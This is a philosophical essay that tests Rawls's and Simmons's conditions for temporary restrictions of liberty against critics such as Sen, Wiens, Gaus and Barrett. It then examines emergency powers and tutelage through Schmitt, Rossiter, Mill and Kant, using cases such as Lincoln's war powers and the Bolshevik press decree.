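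Rawls drew up the list to limit war and to mark out which regimes other peoples must tolerate, and it is too short to govern temporary power. It omits the rights to free expression, peaceful assembly and taking part in government (Articles 19, 20 and 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights), so a government could silence its critics and cancel elections while respecting everything on the list. Rawls used the term "benevolent absolutism" for a regime that honors human rights but gives its members no meaningful role in political decisions, and he denied that such a regime is well ordered. Lengthening the list to include every basic liberty would solve this problem, but it would forbid even the milder version of B.

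We could instead compare the individual complaints of the people who bear the burdens. Under reform A, a farm worker can complain that the landowners will be able to cancel any law she votes for, for the rest of her life. Under the milder version of B, a city voter can complain that she has no representative for five years. The worker's complaint is stronger, so B may be permissible even though it makes things worse for a while. Because this method never adds complaints together, minor benefits to a million people cannot outweigh the imprisonment of one person.

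But the landowners will also complain, probably more loudly than anyone. To dismiss their complaint, we have to say that they were never entitled to a veto, which is a judgment about what a just society would look like. We therefore need a theory of which complaints are legitimate before we can use this method to decide which are strongest.

Moen (2022), in *Making Sense of Full Compliance*, uses Rawls's ideal theory to measure the complaint that someone is being made to do more than their fair share. Ideal theory assumes that everyone does their part, so we can use it to work out how much each person has to contribute. Moen argues that this fair share stays the same when other people refuse to do theirs. Suppose that just institutions would require ten days of work a year from each of 100 citizens, and 50 refuse. On this view, the state may not make the other 50 work twenty days, though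 they are free to volunteer. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, has no such limit and would ask the willing to do the extra work if that did more good.

Moen is writing about contributions, and the limit becomes very strict if we extend it to liberty. Nobody in a fully just society has to give up the vote for five years to keep its institutions going, so doing so could not be part of anyone's fair share, and B would fail in every version. Moen would not go that far, because he thinks that fairness may deserve special weight but that we must balance it against other values. Fairness then no longer rules out a step by itself, since a large enough gain can outweigh it.

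For restrictions of liberty, the best candidate is Rawls's own priority rule, which he applies to conscription in *The Law of Peoples*. A liberal society may draft its citizens if necessary to defend its free institutions, but it may not make them fight for wealth, natural resources or empire.

The rule gives plausible verdicts on reform B. It can allow five years of decree if they are necessary for equal political liberty. It forbids the same five years if their purpose is to make the country rich, even if the result would score 95 on someone's scale of justice. It also forbids the harsher version, because unequal liberty must be acceptable to those who have less of it, and the imprisoned relatives gain nothing for their own liberty in return. To apply the rule, we need to know which liberties rise and fall, and for whom, so a single score for the whole society is not enough.

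Reading the priority rule into the word "permissible" adds something that is not in Rawls's formula. Because a job is not a basic liberty, the rule also does not determine how much hardship a government may cause when it closes the estates and thousands of people lose their jobs. Moen's fair shares might help determine that.

### How strong is the claim?

Simmons presents his account of the tests as the best reading of Rawls. He argues that because Rawls's nonideal theory aims to achieve perfect justice eventually, a policy must be part of a strategy for achieving it. He also defends the approach as a way to think about justice. But a reader who believes that nonideal theory should only remove the worst abuses can accept his reading of Rawls and still reject the conclusion.

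The path requirement, in the form "an unjust arrangement is permissible *only* as a step toward a just one", is also stronger than the sentence it rests on. Rawls described the policies nonideal theory is meant to find, which does not imply that all others are forbidden. He wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that institutions are unjust to the extent that they depart from the ideal "without sufficient reason", and being on a path to justice may not be the only sufficient reason. Moving from "this policy is not part of the strategy" to "nobody may adopt it" requires a further premise, such as that citizens have a claim to full justice which a government may not bargain away. That premise is attractive for reform A, where the government would be signing away the equal vote of people not yet born.

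Rejecting A is much less attractive if the country has no route to 95, now or later. A then blocks no better reform, and refusing it would leave the farm workers with 50 when they could have had 70. Simmons can accept this, because his remark about the peaks concerns feasible paths, and blocking an imaginary path does no harm. The case against A is therefore only as strong as the evidence that a better route exists, and a government that turns down the pact owes the workers that evidence.

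The tests apply both when poverty or history hinders justice and when people refuse to act justly. Hendrix points out that the two are usually mixed, since people who block reform often believe they are entitled to. Even if the landowners sincerely think their veto protects the country, the government must still ask whether its response is permissible and what it will lead to.

But the tests do not fit every departure from justice. They apply to policies, and a farm worker who lies to a guard to escape from an estate is not carrying out a policy. It would be odd to condemn her lie because it brings the country no closer to equal liberty. The tests also fit badly when a government is only trying to stop things from getting worse. Suppose a mob is about to attack a minority district, and the government confines the whole city to its homes for three nights. Afterward the country is exactly as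 just as it was the week before. Simmons could say that the curfew kept progress toward justice possible, but the residents of the district would have been entitled to protection even if no progress had been possible.

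## Can the requirement guide anyone who does not know the ideal or the path?

A government can know that a temporary power is a step toward justice only if it knows which societies its country could become, which of them would be the most just, and which changes now would bring the country closer to that one. Barrett (2020) argues in *Social Reform in a Complex World* that nobody can know any of this with enough confidence to justify giving up justice in the short term. Other critics think that a picture of the just society would not help us even if we had one. If these critics are right, rulers cannot tell whether they meet the path requirement, and dishonest ones can always claim that they do.

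### Comparing two options

Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, proposed a comparative theory of justice because he thought the traditional kind was out of touch with practical realities. He argued that we can rank two options without knowing which of all possible options is best. Real societies also fall short of perfect justice in many ways at once, and in his view knowing what perfect justice looks like does not settle which shortfall is worse. He concluded that this knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing between reforms. In openDemocracy's example, considering the *Mona Lisa* the most perfect picture in the world does not settle whether someone prefers a Picasso or a Van Gogh, and nobody has to decide which picture is perfect to choose between those two.

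Simmons replies that the better of two options may be a dead end. This is true of the pact with the landowners, which improves the country and then blocks further improvement. But Sen's method can account for dead ends if it compares whole futures instead of next steps. A government could compare forty years under the pact with forty years without it. It would have to judge whether a score above 70 is probably achievable, but it wouldn't need to know whether the highest possible score is 90 or 95. So Simmons's objection seems to require only a rough idea of what the pact would rule out.

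Comparing futures, unlike comparing the heights of mountains, requires weighing losses at one time against gains at another. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) points out that a theory for real conditions must also tell us how to weigh different principles, and what to do if reaching a more just state means sacrificing one generation for later ones. Two governments could agree on how just each year would be under every reform and still disagree about whether to accept five bad years for the sake of better ones later.

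### The second best

Following an ideal by copying as many of its features as possible can backfire, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956. An economy is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, if it meets a certain set of conditions. According to their theorem of the second best, when an economy cannot meet one of these conditions, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

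The same thing can happen in politics. Suppose a district has 100 townspeople and 150 workers who live on one estate. An ideal election there meets three conditions: nobody can punish a voter, every adult has a vote, and people vote openly, so that they answer to their neighbors for their choices. The first condition fails because the landowner can evict any worker who votes against him and the government cannot stop him.

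The district does better meeting either of the other conditions alone than meeting both. If it gives everyone a vote and keeps open voting, the landowner controls 150 of the 250 votes and wins every election. If it gives everyone a vote but makes the ballot secret, the workers can vote as they like. If it keeps open voting but gives only the townspeople a vote, the workers have no say, but at least the landowner does not rule the district.

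Barrett treats the theorem as one instance of the general fact that the effect of each institution depends on the others. For example, a policy that ignores race may be just where the races are already equal, but may entrench inequality where they are not. The theorem shows that we cannot assume a society becomes more just whenever it becomes more like the ideal, but it does not show that partial reform usually does harm.

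Steinhoff (2015) uses the theorem against Rawls in *The Uselessness of Rawls's "Ideal Theory"*. In a society where everyone complied with just rules, a penal system would be a waste of public money. Abolishing punishment would therefore make an actual society more like the ideal one but less just.

The path requirement survives this objection because it allows steps that take a society further from the ideal for a while. As Barrett notes, such a step still counts as progress if it shortens the time until the society reaches the ideal or makes the society more likely to reach it. Reform B, in which the government rules by decree for five years, is a step of this kind.

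The theorem still matters when a temporary power ends, because a government that returns liberties one at a time cannot measure its progress by counting them. In the district above, restoring the workers' votes before introducing a secret ballot would let the landowner decide every election. This also gives a government an excuse for delay, since it can always say that some other condition is not ready. The excuse deserves belief only if the government names the missing condition, explains how its absence would make the returned liberty harmful, and is working to meet it.

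### From an ideal society to a real one

Steinhoff's main objection is that we cannot infer what justice requires in any real society from Rawls's ideal theory alone. He reads the theory as a conditional claim that if a society is closed to other societies and everyone in it complies with the principles of justice, then its basic structure is just if and only if it satisfies Rawls's two principles. No real society meets the two assumptions, so any conclusion about a real society needs a further premise, which he calls a bridging principle. He says Rawls's followers have had forty years to find a plausible one and have failed.

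Simmons's bridging principle is that we should work toward the society that ideal theory describes. Steinhoff thinks this leads to absurd goals, because a closed society would resemble North Korea, and a society in which nobody ever acted unjustly would require impartiality so complete that it left no room for love or friendship.

The complaint about closed societies is weak, because Rawls assumed isolation only "for the time being", to simplify the problem. But the logical point is sound, and Rawls partly conceded it when he said that his principles might not hold under other conditions. Anyone who applies them to a temporary power needs a premise about the actual world. A modest premise is that adults have a claim to equal political liberty even when some of their neighbors break the rules. This moral claim is plausible, but Rawls's account of a fully compliant society supports it only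 indirectly, so we have to defend it directly.

Steinhoff would probably say that this makes the ideal theory unnecessary. Yet he recommends aiming for institutions that would be completely just in an open society where some people break the rules. This is also a long-term goal, and a government could ask whether restricting liberty brings it closer. His objection therefore replaces Rawls's ideal with a more realistic one but leaves the path requirement in place.

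He also accuses Simmons of fanaticism, arguing that if permissible acts are judged only by whether they promote the ideal, nobody may take a vacation when they could be promoting justice. This is a good objection to a complete theory of how people should live. It is weaker against a requirement for rulers, since a minister who has suspended elections has no right to delay registering voters because he would rather do something else.

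### Does the ideal add any information?

Wiens (2014), in *Against Ideal Guidance*, rejects Sen's argument as it stands, because a thing can be useful without being necessary or sufficient. A travel guide to Argentina, for instance, may improve a trip that would have gone well without it. Wiens tries to show that ideals are less useful than travel guides because they tell us nothing we would not learn anyway. After Eva Erman and Niklas Möller criticized his argument, Wiens (2022), in *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, granted that they were largely right and rebuilt it. The new version runs roughly as follows:

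1. The right long-term goal is the best society that we could actually reach.
2. Theorists choose their ideal by asking which society would best realize values such as freedom and equality under favorable assumptions, for example that citizens have an effective sense of justice.
3. We cannot establish that this society is the best reachable one, or even that the best reachable one resembles it, until we have identified the best reachable one.
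4. Once we have identified the best reachable society, we have our goal, and the ideal adds nothing.

Suppose an architect has designed the best possible house for flat ground, but her client owns a steep hillside. To find out whether the design is also the best one for the hillside, she has to work out what the best hillside house would be, and once she has done that, she no longer needs the first design.

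The third premise may be too strong. The architect cannot establish that the flat design is best until she has studied the slope fully, but she may reasonably guess parts of it from the start, such as where the kitchen should be. Likewise, an ideal might provide some evidence about the best reachable society without proving what it is. More basically, Simmons already describes Rawls's target as the most just institutional structure that people can achieve, given human nature and the nature of the world. If so, this is also Wiens's goal, and the argument refutes only those who set goals without asking what is feasible.

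That reply requires someone to identify the best reachable society, and Wiens doubts that anyone can. He adds that if we cannot, "so much the worse" for the view that an ideal should be our target.

In the earlier paper, Wiens also argued that ideal principles are a poor standard for ranking real societies. In his example, with incomes filled in, rich investors threaten to move their money abroad. The first society gives in, so its poorest members earn 20,000 a year and its richest earn 2.6 million. The second society limits inequality more strictly, and its poorest earn 18,000 while its richest earn 900,000. Rawls's second principle favors the first society because its poorest are better off. Wiens thinks the second is more faithful to the freedom and equality that the principle was meant to express, because it does not let an elite dictate terms to everyone else.

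Many readers will agree with him about the two societies. But he stipulates that both respect the basic liberties equally, so the example does not count against the restoration condition's use of equal liberty as a standard.

### Distance and error

In the mountain metaphor, the climber can at least see the peaks. Gaus (2018) says he took the metaphor from other political philosophers and developed it using "rugged landscape models". He objects that the further a society is from our own, the less we know about how just it would be.

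As Barrett presents the argument, we can test our beliefs about our own society. If economists predict that a higher minimum wage will increase unemployment and it does not, they can correct their model, but nobody can do this for a society that has never existed. The more an imagined society differs from ours, the more predictions we have to make about it, and because these predictions depend on one another, a mistake about one institution spreads to the rest. Gaus calls this "error inflation". Most candidates for the ideal are very different from any existing society, so we know least about the societies we are supposed to make sacrifices for.

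Confidence in a plan can fall quickly as the number of predictions it depends on grows. Suppose that each prediction has a 90 percent chance of being right, provided that the earlier ones were. The chance that five in a row are right is then 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. For ten it is 35 percent, and for twenty it is 12 percent. The 90 percent figure is invented, but a plan to change twenty institutions at once would need extraordinarily accurate predictions to have a high chance of success.

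Barrett adds time as a second source of error. A reform may create a group with an interest in preventing the next reform, or provoke a backlash, as Prohibition did in the United States. Inventions and wars also change what is possible in ways nobody foresees. So even someone who knew exactly what the ideal society was could not say which of today's reforms would lead to it.

Barrett still agrees with Simmons that fixing one injustice at a time is shortsighted, because solving one problem can make others harder to solve. He also does not think prediction is hopeless, because some deliberate reforms have worked and people understand institutions better than they used to.

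How strongly the argument counts against a temporary power depends on what the power is for. Many countries have independent courts and competitive elections, so there is plenty of evidence about how they work. A government that postpones an election for a year to compile a voter register is therefore predicting something fairly familiar, unlike one that takes control of the whole economy for thirty years to build an entirely new kind of society. So it seems that the more distant and unfamiliar the promised society is, the less liberty a government may take away to bring it about.

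### Who judges the ideal and the obstacles?

Hendrix worries about errors of prediction that favor the people who make them, rather than honest, random ones. Besides the explanations of injustice he takes from Mill and Marx, he discusses one from the twentieth-century French philosopher Michel Foucault. On this view, institutions train people in ways of thinking that help the institutions keep control. Schools produce knowledge about how to make students manageable, and businesses produce knowledge about how to make workers productive. The institutions that survive are those that direct people most effectively, even if their beliefs are false or their effects unjust.

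Hendrix applies this to philosophers. Universities reward them for the size of their academic audience and train them on a common list of great thinkers. They therefore have reason to distrust their own ideas about what people are like, how laws would work and what stands in the way of justice. A large organization set up to carry out a master plan for justice would have the same problem, since it would develop its own obsessions and reasons to continue.

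His argument applies at least as strongly to a body with emergency powers, although he does not discuss one. Its staff would become experts on the danger it was created to fight, so the government would naturally ask them whether the danger had passed. But their budgets and promotions would depend on that danger, and they could all be sincere and still see threats that an outsider would not.

A skeptic could turn the argument against Hendrix, whose own views also come from a university, but Hendrix draws only a limited conclusion from it. He thinks the ideal still has logical priority, because we cannot call a change an improvement without some idea of what it is moving toward, but we need not work out the ideal first. Physicists accept that a unified theory of all the forces would be more fundamental than separate theories of gravity and the nuclear forces, yet they study gravity without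 waiting for one. He suggests that we likewise start with injustices we already know how to reduce, and listen to the activists fighting them.

He also thinks that the highest mountain may move, because a new technology can make a once-just arrangement unjust or unstable. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, observes that the image of mountains has deeply shaped this debate. The image is misleading in at least one respect, because climbing a mountain doesn't change it, while a government that rules by decree for ten years changes the economy, the courts and people's habits, and so changes which societies the country can reach next.

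### Moving without a fixed destination

Several philosophers have tried to keep a theory of transition while admitting how little we know. Pablo Gilabert argues that when people cannot yet bring about a just arrangement, they may still have a duty to make it possible. For example, a country that cannot hold fair trials this year because it has no trained judges can open a law school. Wiens uses a similar idea of feasibility, counting a society as practically possible if we can act now to create the circumstances in which we could realize it.

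Such duties prevent a ruler from treating his country's unreadiness as a permanent excuse. They also require less foresight than a complete plan, since it is often easier to identify the next obstacle than the final goal. But most capacities can serve more than one purpose. For example, police officers trained to protect polling stations can also close them. A ruler who spends ten years expanding what the state can do may leave citizens less able to govern themselves, so it matters whose abilities he expands.

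In *Dynamic Ideal Theory*, a dissertation that Simmons advised, Carroll argues against a fixed ideal because theorists know too little and society keeps changing, and he proposes a dynamic ideal theory instead. If this means that we may revise the goal as we learn, it answers Hendrix's worry about moving mountains. But it would also let a ruler who wanted to stay in power revise the goal each time the country came close to it, so somebody else would have to approve the revisions.

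Barrett thinks we should drop the ideal as a goal altogether and instead make institutions more "progressive", meaning better at improving themselves. A progressive society tries out many promising reforms, keeps those that work, drops those that fail and learns from both. It can do this through democratic debate and voting, or by letting different regions try different laws at the same time. He thinks we should sometimes accept a little less justice now in return for institutions that will correct themselves more reliably later.

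The ideally progressive society may be as hard to identify as the ideally just one, but Barrett argues that we do not need to identify it. We can look for particular defects in how a society learns. For example, politicians who exaggerate what a reform will achieve then have a reason to prevent anyone from measuring the results. Fixing one such defect usually makes the next easier to see. Barrett claims only that this approach is better than the alternatives, not that it always leads to the most justice in the long run.

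Barrett and Buchanan (2023), in *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World*, argue that experiments can also resolve uncertainty about which goals are worth pursuing, not only about how to achieve them. But they warn that people may never try the most informative experiments. A ruler who alone decides what to test will probably not test whether the country could be governed without him.

### A thinner requirement

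These proposals suggest a weaker version of the path requirement. When people disagree about the ideal or do not know how to reach it, those in power should avoid irreversible steps and keep people able to choose again. Barrett comes close to this when he recommends being reluctant to adopt policies that are hard to undo. The two parts of this requirement need separate arguments.

The case for reversibility follows fairly directly from the objections. We predict distant effects badly and judge a reform better after trying it than before, so the ability to undo it is valuable. Suppose a reform has a 60 percent chance of raising a country from 50 to 80 on the scale of justice, and a 40 percent chance of lowering it to 30. If the country can never undo the reform, its expected score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30, or 60. If it can return to 50 after a failure, its expected score rises to 68, ignoring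 the years lost to the failed trial.

This gives us a reason to avoid irreversible steps, but not to forbid them. If making the reform permanent would raise the score on success from 80 to 95, its expected score with no way back would be 69, higher than that of the reversible reform. The best reply is that error inflation makes estimates like 95 especially unreliable. That is a reason to distrust such calculations, but a good enough prospect could still justify the risk.

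Even in this weak form, the requirement is useful for judging the landowners' pact. The pact's worst feature is the clause that forbids anyone to amend the veto, and the government can see this without knowing whether the country could ever reach 95. The government should ask for the same wages, schools and votes in a pact that later legislatures can change. If the landowners refuse, the requirement does not settle whether to accept 70 or stay at 50.

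Reversibility is also not always good. The abolition of slavery, for example, should be hard to undo. Barrett accepts that a rule against every kind of lock-in would be too simple, and thinks that institutions which solve a problem should remain stable for as long as they solve it. An institution may also be reversible even though its effects on people are not. Closing a detention camp after five years does not give the prisoners those years back. The requirement therefore cannot replace the test of moral permissibility.

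The second part, keeping people able to choose again, is harder to derive from ignorance. A dictator could carefully measure the results of his policies, abandon those that fail and keep every option open for himself. All his policies would be reversible, but only by him. If we do not know what a just society looks like, what is wrong with his rule?

One answer is that the dictator will make mistakes and not find out. The people who live under a policy often notice its failures first, and those who run it have reasons to hide them. This supports a free press, a right to protest and probably elections. But the argument depends on the facts, and it would be much weaker if the dictator had excellent surveys and acted on them. It might also favor extra votes for well-informed citizens, if they were better at spotting mistakes.

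The other answer is that people are entitled to a say in how others rule them, even if they would decide no better than the dictator. Most people would give this answer, but it is a moral ideal. It is close to the part of Rawls's first principle that protects political liberty, and a defender of benevolent absolutism would reject it. So the thinner requirement does not follow from the objections alone.

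But this ideal differs from the one the critics attack. Gaus's argument is about predicting how an unfamiliar society would work, and we don't need such a prediction to know that someone who cannot vote out her rulers has lost something. Wiens objects to drawing goals from idealized societies, but his own model starts from values such as freedom and equality. Both could accept a claim to equal political standing and still deny that anyone knows what perfect justice looks like.

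The claim makes the requirement demanding in just the cases where a ruler would most like to use it. As soon as a government suspends elections, people lose the ability to choose again, however reversible its other policies are. If any such suspension can satisfy the requirement, it must restore that ability while people can still use it, and the restoration cannot depend on the government judging that they are ready.

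## Must an emergency measure restore the old order or lead to a just one?

A government that promises to restore liberty may mean that it will bring back the order that existed before the emergency, or that it will create a just order, which the country may never have had. The American Civil War shows how different these can be. In April 1861, President Abraham Lincoln authorized the army to hold people without bringing them before a judge. Suppose the South had surrendered a year later, and Lincoln had given every prisoner a hearing and left everything else as it was in 1860. He would have restored the old order completely, and nearly four million people would still have been slaves. Instead, on January 1, 1863, he used his war powers to declare most of them free. This was a major advance toward equal liberty, but it permanently changed the order he had set out to save.

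Under Rawls's restoration condition and Simmons's path requirement, a policy must lead to a just society, whereas much of the writing on emergency powers requires only that an emergency measure restore the old order.

### Returning to the old order

In *Dictatorship*, the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt (1926) defined dictatorship as state power that is free of legal constraints and serves to overcome an abnormal situation, such as a war. A *commissarial* dictator is commissioned under the existing constitution to restore the normal state of affairs, and he may suspend parts of that constitution but may not replace it. A *sovereign* dictator has the task of bringing about a new normal state of affairs by creating a new constitution, and he acts after the old one has gone and before the new one is in force.

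The model for the commissarial dictator is Roman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, Rome formally delegated this power for a limited time so that the dictator could defend the republic by means outside the law. Schmitt's examples of sovereign dictatorship include the German National Assembly of 1919, which held all state power until its new constitution took effect. But he noted that a revolutionary party can also rule in this way, claiming to know the people's true will and calling its rule provisional until they can express that will freely. The party itself decides when the people are free enough, and nobody outside it can establish that they are, whereas everyone can see when an assembly has finished writing a constitution.

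In 1921, Schmitt tied dictatorship to "pursuing a concrete result", as quoted in Docupedia's *Dictatorship*. That describes driving out an invader but not preparing a people for freedom. Because a dictator can misstate or change his purpose, citizens need conditions they can check in order to use this distinction. Schmitt's own loyalties changed when he sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial.

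The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), offered eleven. He had studied emergency government in Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and concluded that democracies had repeatedly needed such powers to survive. In short, his conditions are:

1. The power is necessary, or even indispensable, to preserve the state and its constitutional order.
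2. Those who will hold the power do not decide to create it.
3. The government provides for the power's end before it begins.
4. Every use of the power has a basis in the constitution or the law.
5. The holders suspend no right or procedure unless the crisis absolutely requires it.
6. Their measures are not permanent in character or effect.
7. The government includes people from every group that wants to defend the constitution.
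8. Officials answer afterward for everything they did.
9. Those who hold the power do not decide when it ends.
10. The power ends when the crisis does.
11. The country then returns as completely as possible to its earlier political condition.

Condition 9 matters most, because without it nobody can enforce the other conditions on ending the power. If the holder decides when to end it, condition 10 means only that his power ends when he thinks the crisis has. Rossiter wanted the legislature to decide, and to stay in session throughout the emergency if it could. He admitted that this often fails, because a legislature with a disciplined party majority will usually agree with its leaders. He also admitted that Lincoln had appointed himself, and thought Lincoln had no alternative.

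Condition 8 can work against condition 9. Levinson and Balkin's *Constitutional Dictatorship*, an article that shares its title with Rossiter's book, defines such a system by its lack of "timely legal checks". Holding officials responsible afterward makes up for this lack, but an official who expects to go to prison when the emergency ends has a strong reason to prolong it. If he also controls the decision to end it, the threat of punishment may do more harm than good.

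The return view has a deeper problem, which Rossiter recognized. He thought every use of emergency powers leaves the state permanently stronger, but he accepted this because he thought it better to become "one-tenth of a permanent dictatorship" than to lose the whole constitution. The fraction was a figure of speech, but taking it literally shows how the losses compound. If a country loses a tenth of its remaining freedom in each crisis, it keeps 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, after seven crises, yet each of the seven governments could claim to have restored nearly all the freedom it found. Rossiter expected emergencies to become more frequent in the atomic age. Measuring a country against equal liberty would reveal this kind of decline, while comparing it only with its condition just before the latest crisis would not.

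Emancipation is an awkward case for conditions 6 and 11, since a complete return would have meant putting people back into slavery. Rossiter made an exception for it, holding that Lincoln had a moral right to take a revolutionary step to preserve the Union as long as the people or their representatives eventually approved it, which they did through the Thirteenth Amendment in 1865. But this exception justifies emancipation only as a means of winning the war, so it would not have applied if freeing the slaves had not helped the army. The path requirement gives a better reason: the slaves had a claim to liberty whether or not it helped anyone else. They also had no vote on the amendment, and it would be strange to think that their freedom needed the approval of the people who had denied it to them.

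### Advancing to a just one

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill wrote that he was "far from condemning" temporary dictatorship in cases of extreme emergency, and noted that free nations had once conferred absolute power by their own choice. But he held that accepting it, even for a strictly limited time, "can only be excused" if the dictator uses all of his power for "removing the obstacles which debar the nation from the enjoyment of freedom". A dictator could meet this condition even if the nation had not been free before.

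Mill's examples are Solon of Athens and Pittacus of Mytilene, who held special powers in Greek cities in the sixth century BC. By ancient accounts, Solon cancelled debts, freed Athenians whose creditors had enslaved them, and then left the city for ten years. Pittacus gave up his power after a decade. Because Mill's standard includes the word "whole", a dictator who spends nine years removing obstacles to freedom and one year enriching his family does not meet it.

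The passage comes at the end of a long argument against good despots. Mill argued that even a wise and kind despot makes his subjects passive, because few people will learn about public affairs if they cannot affect them. He thought the mild despotism of Augustus had prepared the Romans to put up with Tiberius, who was much worse. If this is right, a long period of good unelected government weakens a people's ability to govern themselves, so each additional year makes it harder to end the arrangement safely.

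Mill also described how a despotism could weaken itself. Suppose a monarch permits a free press, local self-government and an elected council, but keeps the final say. Sooner or later public opinion will turn against one of his policies. He must then give way and become a constitutional king, suppress his critics, or face a lasting conflict that he will eventually lose. This would alarm a ruler who wants to stay, but one who means his power to be temporary should welcome it. Whether he allows such freedoms early is therefore good evidence of what he intends.

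One article of Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) forbids any state to acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. States that have already done so must give the acquired states their freedom back. They may take some time over it if haste would damage the goal, but they may not delay "until doomsday".

This example concerns restoring an old order, because the acquired states were free before. Kant reasoned the same way about moving to a more just order. *Kant on Permissive Law* (2025) explains that he let rulers keep an unjust constitution while premature reform threatened to bring anarchy, since a poor legal order is better than none. Meanwhile, they had a duty to reform it toward justice. The permission and the prohibition have the same goal, so the permission lasts only as long as the delay serves that goal.

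Kant's permission applies to injustices that already exist. A state may keep an earlier acquisition for a while, but it may not make a new one. On Kant's reasoning, a new president who inherits rule by decree from a dictator might take two years to dismantle it if doing so in a week would provoke a coup. The same reasoning does not let an elected president introduce rule by decree for two years. Citing Kant in support of a new emergency power therefore goes beyond what he wrote.

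Whether a government that takes emergency power must restore the old order or build a just one seems to depend on why it took power. If it took power to deal with a flood, citizens are entitled to have their liberties back when the flood ends. The government may also owe them a more just society, but it owed them that before the flood, and it gained no authority from the emergency to pursue that goal by decree. If it took power because the old order was unjust, restoring that order would defeat the purpose. A ruler who takes power to deal with a flood and stays on to reform the land laws has changed his justification and needs new authority. The two justifications can also overlap, as they did in the United States, where slavery had helped cause the Civil War and fully restoring the old order would have brought the danger back.

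Even a government that aims at a more just order must give back what people were entitled to. In the country with the landowners' veto, the landowners should get back their votes, but not their veto, after the five years of rule by decree.

### Tutelage

Mill's Greek dictators ruled with their cities' consent and then gave up power. But he also defended despotism over people who had not consented to it. In *On Liberty* (1859), he called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. His harshest charge against good despotism, that it does more harm than bad despotism, leaves room for this because he limits it to countries "at all advanced in civilisation". Mill had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. British rule there lasted another eighty-eight years after *On Liberty* appeared.

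The Bolsheviks made a similar promise based on a different theory. Schmitt notes that they took up the phrase "dictatorship of the proletariat" from Marx and Engels to justify seizing the state by force and breaking with democratic and legal principles. In theory, a workers' state was necessary only during the transition to communism, to break the resistance of the old ruling class. When the Bolsheviks issued a decree against hostile newspapers in November 1917, they called it temporary and promised to repeal it once normal conditions returned. Two months later, they dispersed an elected constituent assembly in which they held about a quarter of the seats. The Communist Party gave up its monopoly of power only in 1990.

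Allowing only a return to the old order would have been a poor standard in both cases, even though rulers can always promise a glorious future to justify anything more ambitious. Russia would have gone back to the tsar or to a weak provisional government, and most Indians would have gone back to princes who also denied them the vote. It would be better to find the conditions that these cases failed to meet.

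Good intentions do not separate acceptable cases from unacceptable ones, because Mill and many Bolsheviks were probably sincere. Neither promise had a fixed date, and Lenin wrote in 1917 that how long the state would take to wither away had to remain an open question. A date would have helped, but a ruler who sets one can also move it. Mill's demand for actual improvement is useful in principle, but in India the British measured the improvement themselves.

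Rossiter's condition 9 rules out the Bolshevik case, since the party itself decided when its power would end. The condition applies less clearly to India. Parliament, not the Company's officials, decided how long British rule would last, and in 1858 it transferred India from the Company to the Crown. Parliament was an outside judge with real power, but it answered to British voters. Condition 9 therefore also needs to require that the body that can end the power answer to the people who live under it.

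Mill himself adds another condition. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Mill’s Considerations on Representative Government* (2023), he grants that a people may be unprepared for good institutions, but says that "to kindle a desire for them is a necessary part of the preparation". He adds that recommending an institution teaches people to run it as well as to want it. On this view, a ruler who says he is preparing people for self-government cannot consistently silence those who call for it. The Bolsheviks did so with their press decree, as did the British authorities in India when they jailed nationalist writers for sedition.

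Kant would have objected earlier. He accused European trading nations of using commerce in India as a pretext for bringing in soldiers to oppress its people. His article against acquiring states would have ruled out many of the Company's annexations, whatever improvements the Company promised. He would have asked whether each year of delay in territory Britain already held was bringing freedom closer.

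People who cannot yet govern themselves may still be very good at deciding when a tutor should leave, because judging whether a ruler has stayed too long is much easier than running a treasury. This answers the objection, which a defender of tutelage could raise, that these conditions beg the question by assuming such people are fit to decide. Rawls's limits on paternalism also apply, because they require evidence that someone's reason has failed, and no one has such evidence about a whole nation of adults.

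The conditions would prevent many long periods of tutelage, but also a few short and successful ones. For example, they would have condemned the American-led occupation of Japan after 1945, which no Japanese body could end, even though it finished in 1952 with a democratic constitution in place. An occupation that follows a war of aggression may, however, have a separate justification.

### When no exit is secure

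A better design could have solved most of the problems discussed so far. The hardest case is one in which the only effective measure cannot be reliably ended. For example, suppose an island republic faces an invasion. One commander could organize its defense, but he demands control of the army, the courts and the radio stations, and nobody would be able to remove him. Without him, the island has a 10 percent chance of driving off the invader. With him, it has a 90 percent chance, but there is only a 50 percent chance that he would give up power afterward. Appointing him therefore gives the islanders a 45 percent chance of being free again, compared with 10 percent if they refuse.

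Rawls's restoration condition, in its revised wording, forbids the appointment because nobody can make sure the restrictions will end. It is less clear whether the appointment meets the path requirement. A 45 percent chance is not what we usually mean by "likely to be effective", but the appointment is still the islanders' best route to a free society.

The answer changes if the danger is smaller. Suppose the island has a 70 percent chance of driving off the invader without the commander. He would still raise this to 90 percent, but lower the islanders' chance of being free from 70 to 45 percent. In general, the appointment makes freedom more likely only if the chance of survival with him, multiplied by the chance that he leaves, is greater than the chance of survival without him. A ruler who describes only the danger therefore leaves out the chance that he will stay in power. Here, the commander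 would have to be at least 78 percent likely to leave.

The calculation treats conquest and the commander's permanent rule as equally bad, but one may be worse. The political philosopher Michael Walzer gives more weight to survival. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a state may deliberately attack civilians only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an extraordinary kind, such as the massacre or enslavement of a people. He thought Britain may have faced such an emergency when it stood alone against Nazi Germany and had few other ways to strike back, but that it kept bombing German cities long after the emergency had passed.

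Walzer was writing about killing in war, so applying his view to emergency government extends it. If the invader intends to massacre the islanders, Walzer's reasoning would probably support appointing the commander even if the commander were certain to stay in power, since people who survive under a dictator may yet become free. It would not support the appointment if the invader only wanted tribute. Walzer's standard thus requires a graver danger than the path requirement does, but it does not require a way to end the commander's rule.

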